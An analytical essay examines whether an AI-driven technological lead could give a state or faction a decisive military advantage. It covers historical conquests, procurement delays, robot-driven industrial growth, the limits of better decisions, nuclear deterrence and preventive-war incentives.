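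Nobody can test his comparison between 1939 Germany and the world of 1910. German tanks and bombers would have had no equals in 1910. But Germany imported most of its oil, and its aircraft needed better petrol than anyone made in 1910. Germany could probably have overrun much of Europe before its stocks ran out, but conquering the world would have taken longer.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes real wars that small forces won with only a modest lead in technology.

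| Conquest | The invaders | What else helped them |
|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 men at first, about 1,000 at the final assault | 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, and smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | A civil war, an epidemic and the capture of the emperor |
| Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Better ships, local allies and some support from home |

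He credits the invaders' technology and their experience in strategy and diplomacy. Readers objected that disease explained more. He added a caveat about times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Albuquerque's success supports him, since no epidemic helped the Portuguese, but Albuquerque seized ports, not whole empires. In Mexico, Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took the capital, so the case is better evidence for the value of recruiting a ruler's enemies than for any particular size of technological lead.

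A technological lead large enough to destroy an army can still be too small, or the wrong tool, for governing a country. In 2001 the Taliban in Afghanistan fought mostly with weapons left over from the Soviet war, which had ended in 1989. American forces and their Afghan allies drove them from power in about two months, but the Taliban retook power 20 years later. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that lack of military strength was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred government in Afghanistan and Iraq.

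A 20-year lead would probably let a 2026 brigade with thousands of drones do terrible damage to an otherwise similar 2006 brigade in the first weeks. The older brigade would have no interceptor drones and few jammers suited to FPV drones, and its officers would still gather vehicles near the front. If it survived, it could hang nets and buy commercial drone parts within months, because many countermeasures to a new weapon are cheap.

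### Measuring the gap in normal years

The earlier formula for a lead in the field, which adjusts a research lead for each side's fielding delay, can also include the pace of progress. If technology is advancing A times faster than normal, and all the delays are in years, then:

gap in normal years = A × (research lead + rival's fielding delay − own fielding delay)

The table applies this to a leader whose researchers are half a year ahead.

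| Pace of progress (A) | Leader's fielding delay | Rival's fielding delay | Gap between the two forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | Half a normal year |
| 10 | 2 years | 2 years | 5 normal years |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 2 years | None |
| 10 | 3 years | 2 years | 5 normal years in the rival's favour |

When AI progresses at ten times the normal pace, an extra six months of procurement paperwork cancels a six-month research lead, and an extra year puts the leader's troops six months behind. Faster progress increases the benefit of a research lead and the harm from slow procurement equally.

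Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If that lag held while progress ran at ten times the normal pace, and both countries fielded new technology equally fast, American forces would be ahead by about six years of normal progress. Progress would have to run at about 50 times the normal pace for a seven-month lead to equal Kokotajlo's 30 years.

Forecasts of such a speed-up vary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote one prediction of a century's technological progress in a decade, which would make A equal to 10. They also cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They add that sceptics expect procurement and production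 to hold back even brilliant ideas.

The formula is too simple because it assumes all technology advances at the same speed. AI may help programmers write guidance software ten times faster while a new jet engine still needs thousands of hours on a test stand. A large gap could then open in drone software but hardly any in aircraft.

### Davidson's army of a century ago

Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change the world. In *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, he considers what happens if technological progress runs 30 times faster than normal while an army takes three years to buy equipment. The army's equipment would be "effectively 100 years outdated" (30 times three is 90). The American military spends about $1 trillion a year, and Davidson suggests that a company or a faction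 inside the government could perhaps defeat it with 1% of that, or $10 billion.

The gap can't reach that size until the faster pace has lasted three years. For the first three years, the army is still receiving equipment that engineers designed before the speed-up. If t is the number of years since progress sped up and D is the army's delay, then until t reaches D:

distance behind the frontier = A × t + (D − t)

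The frontier also consists of designs, which can't be used in combat until they are built. The last column of the table shows how far ahead a competitor would be if it needed one year to test and build each new weapon.

| Years since the speed-up | Army's distance behind the frontier | Army's distance behind a competitor that fields in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 normal years | 2 normal years |
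| 1 | 32 | 2 |
| 2 | 61 | 31 |
| 3 | 90 | 60 |

After one year, the best designs would be more than 30 years of normal progress ahead of the army's equipment, but the competitor's weapons would be no further ahead than on the first day. The army would therefore have a year or more to notice and shorten its own delay. A one-year fielding time is optimistic for anything complicated. Anduril took 556 days just to get its uncrewed jet from the start of design to a first flight.

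Davidson does not show why a technological gap would cut the cost to a hundredth. The Manhattan Project cost more than twice his $10 billion in today's money, and by the end of the war it had produced only a few bombs. At the price of a Shahed, $10 billion would buy about 285,000 drones, a formidable force but hardly enough to defeat the United States. A group with much better technology would get more for the same money, but it would still need factories, explosives and test ranges, which are hard to hide.

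His proposed remedies are more persuasive than his cost estimate. He would speed up military procurement, perhaps by automating it, and watch for anyone secretly building weapons. He would also consider delaying rapid technological progress until the military could keep up. He admits that adopting military AI faster goes against the instincts of many people who worry about AI safety.

### Robots that build robots

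A lead in designs would matter much more if factories could multiply without waiting for workers. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, for example through cameras and microphones that they wear, and raises physical output about tenfold.
2. Robots take over all physical work, including the work of making more robots.
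3. Extremely small machines build things to order, and the stock of machines doubles in days or weeks.

The tenfold gain in the first stage comes from multiplying three rough guesses. Workers might become twice as productive, companies might become three times as productive, and twice as many people might do manual work once AI had taken the office jobs. Together these give a gain of 12 times, which is rounded down to ten.

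They estimate the speed of the second stage from American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. The note prints these figures as billions, evidently by mistake. If all that value went into new buildings and machines, the stock would double in 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years. They think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

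As a check, they imagine a $100,000 humanoid robot that does work worth $240,000 a year, which would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories raises the doubling time to one or two years, and savings on human planning and engineering bring it back to about one. Elsewhere in the note, they write that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". They call it a rough research note and say they are not very confident in its methods.

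Forethought also expects the doublings to get faster as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three half a year each, and the three after that a quarter of a year each, the stock would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years without the acceleration. Much of the forecast therefore depends on a learning rate that Forethought borrowed from other industries because it had no reliable data for robots.

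*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate, based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. American military planners used such tables to study how fast industry could mobilise against the Soviet Union. Binder used the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand if machines did all the work.

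He found that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years when he included construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Making the robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changed the result, because they are a small part of the total.

Binder's calculation needs no new inventions after its starting point, but it starts with an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. He thinks such an AI could also control robots, and he writes that current systems are not close to that level. He also expects a slow start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again.

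That slow start matters for his claim that a two-year head start means four times the production:

production advantage = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

If the value of military AI doubles every year, a two-year lead gives the leader 4 times as much value as its rival. The ratio falls to 2.3 if doubling takes 20 months, and to only 1.4 if it takes four years, as it did for electricity at first. A head start gives the smallest advantage at the beginning, when a rival still has time to respond.

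Even a large production advantage can take years to win a war. In 1944 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built about 2.4 times as many aircraft as Germany and Japan, and they were still fighting the following summer. Wartime factories have doubled their output of individual types of weapon in less than a year, but in the scenario Binder and Forethought describe, the entire industrial economy would double repeatedly.

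In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether growing to twice a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage. It could only if the larger economy grew through better technology that its rival doesn't have. An economy growing at 2.3% a year does double in 30 years, but one economy can be larger than another without being more advanced. The American economy is roughly eight times as large as Britain's, and British forces are not decades behind.

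### What better and faster decisions can't do

Horowitz told Schneider that people who expect AI to transform war often picture capabilities jumping at a single moment, with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He thinks AI may instead just keep improving, with armies adopting what they can. He added that nobody knows yet whether a country's military returns rise in line with the quality of its AI. The formula for the gap measures technology, not those returns. Thirty years of progress at the normal pace could matter enormously in missile defence but quite little in planning software.

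Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, divides the possible military gains from AGI into better decisions and faster ones. He argues that better decisions help less than people expect because capable enemies avoid being predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, even a perfect player wins only a third of the rounds against an opponent who chooses at random. The German attack on France in 1940 succeeded partly because the French and British misread it. An AI could have recommended the same attack, but it would still have been a gamble. Weisiger also expects early military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy could find.

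Physical limits restrict how much an army can gain from faster decisions. Each successful system becomes the enemy's main target, so an army would constantly have to replace its best equipment, and the rate of resupply would limit what the AI could do. Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin in cyber operations, though not against systems cut off from every network.

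Weisiger concludes that the first country to use AGI in war would gain real but fairly small advantages. This is convincing for an AGI that commands roughly today's weapons. It is less convincing as a response to Kokotajlo and Davidson, who worry about AI that invents new weapons. Such a weapon could be like a fourth move in rock-paper-scissors that beats the other three, so the player who has it no longer needs to guess what the opponent will do. Weisiger would reply that opponents copy or counter any such move. The war in Ukraine supports him, but there the two sides copied and countered each other over months and had similar technology.

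### Whether a lead could cancel nuclear deterrence

A state with a huge conventional advantage would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders trying to destroy a nuclear arsenal in a surprise attack, because one surviving missile could do intolerable damage. To be decisive against a nuclear power, a lead must therefore prevent even one missile from being used in retaliation.

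Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead might do so by the mid-2030s. He lists what an attacker has to achieve at the same time:

- stop the victim from launching as soon as its sensors detect the attack;
- find and destroy every missile submarine;
- find and destroy every mobile launcher;
- destroy every missile silo, which usually takes almost a direct hit;
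- shoot down whatever survives;
- overcome the reluctance to use nuclear weapons and kill millions of people.

Doing all of this is so hard because an attack that almost completely succeeds still fails. Suppose the victim has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. The attacker's chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Even at 99% each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives, and Pimpale notes that a single submarine can carry hundreds of warheads.

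He thinks these tasks are impractical mainly because of their cost, which AI could lower. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and laser sensors can reach depths of about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine continuously. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could catch surviving missiles. More accurate weapons could destroy silos with much smaller nuclear explosions. He thinks this could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

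His main measure is the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so missile defence is a losing strategy. He then supposes that AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the lagging state still pays $1 million for a missile. That is a hundredfold cut, whereas he predicts that AI could lower military costs by "an order of magnitude", or tenfold.

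He also breaks down the spending of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. About 49 to 69% goes to research and administration, and the rest to making and launching rockets. If interceptors have a similar cost breakdown and AI makes all research and administration free, their price falls by a factor of only two to three.

| What AI achieves | Price of an interceptor | Defence spending per $1 of missiles |
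|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $10 |
| Free research and administration | $3.1 to $5.1 million | $3.10 to $5.10 |
| Tenfold cut | $1 million | $1 |
| Hundredfold cut | $100,000 | $0.10 |

Larger cuts are possible because the price of parts includes a lot of engineering and paperwork. For example, Pimpale says a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. But the advantage he describes requires similar savings on almost everything. The table also assumes one interceptor per missile and no decoys.

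The lagging state would also respond. It could build more silos and submarines, which works until the leader's costs fall far enough. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat a disarming strike even if the attacker had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. A 2026 RAND report on AI and future warfare likewise treats hiding and finding as a contest in which AI can help both sides. A navy that learned of a new way to detect wakes could change how its submarines move long before the attacker had enough satellites.

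Cancelling deterrence would therefore take a much larger and longer lead than winning a conventional battle. A state would need to build several enormous systems, test them without a real war and stay ahead of countermeasures to all of them for years. Pimpale replies that the state wouldn't have to attack, because it would have great bargaining power in every dispute if others believed it could.

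### Why a future lead can cause conflict now

Fearon explained in 1995 why expected changes in power can lead to war even when both sides would prefer a deal. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each of them, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. The lagging state has a 50% chance of winning now, but only a 10% chance once its rival fields new weapons.

value of fighting now = 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

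most the rival would concede later = 100 − (0.9 × 100 − 10) = 20

The rival could promise to hand over more than 20, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise. If the lagging state gains little from waiting, it has a motive to attack before the new weapons exist. If the harm to the lagging state from war would be 60 instead of 10, as it might be in a nuclear war, fighting now is worth −10 and waiting is better.

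Fear of a future weapon sometimes leads to an attack, but leaders have also let rivals catch up when an attack looked feasible. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, before it started up. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, although China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply this reasoning to AI. They expect that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it could deter states from trying to dominate.

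The formula for the gap shows why sabotage could become more tempting as progress speeds up. A six-month delay sets a rival back by half a year of technology at the normal pace, but by five normal years' worth at ten times that pace. Sabotage would also have to come early. Pimpale warns that once the lead is large enough, the leader will already have trained the AI systems that matter.

Horowitz doubts that fear of AGI would lead to a surprise attack. He told Schneider that the attacker would have to believe that AGI arrives at a definite point with a sudden jump in capability, that getting it second is worthless, and that the attacker knows exactly what to hit and when. A leader with any doubt about these would probably wait and try to catch up, especially against a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Schneider suggested that something like Israel's long covert campaign against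 Iran was more likely, with assassinations and sabotage like Stuxnet but no open war. That seems plausible, since a country risks much less with covert attacks than with war and doesn't need to be certain to carry them out.

Uncertainty can also make conflict more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that states cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two states may both expect to win the same war. One may also have hidden access to the other's networks. They also warn that states in a hurry may skip safety work and lose control of the AI. They judge that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to start.

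Governments have begun to react to the prospect of a decisive weapon before anyone has one. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Pimpale expects nuclear powers that fear for their deterrent to enlarge their arsenals, threaten one another's satellites and rely more on launching at the first warning. A missile fired from a submarine on a low path can travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, which would leave a government very little time to check whether a warning was false.
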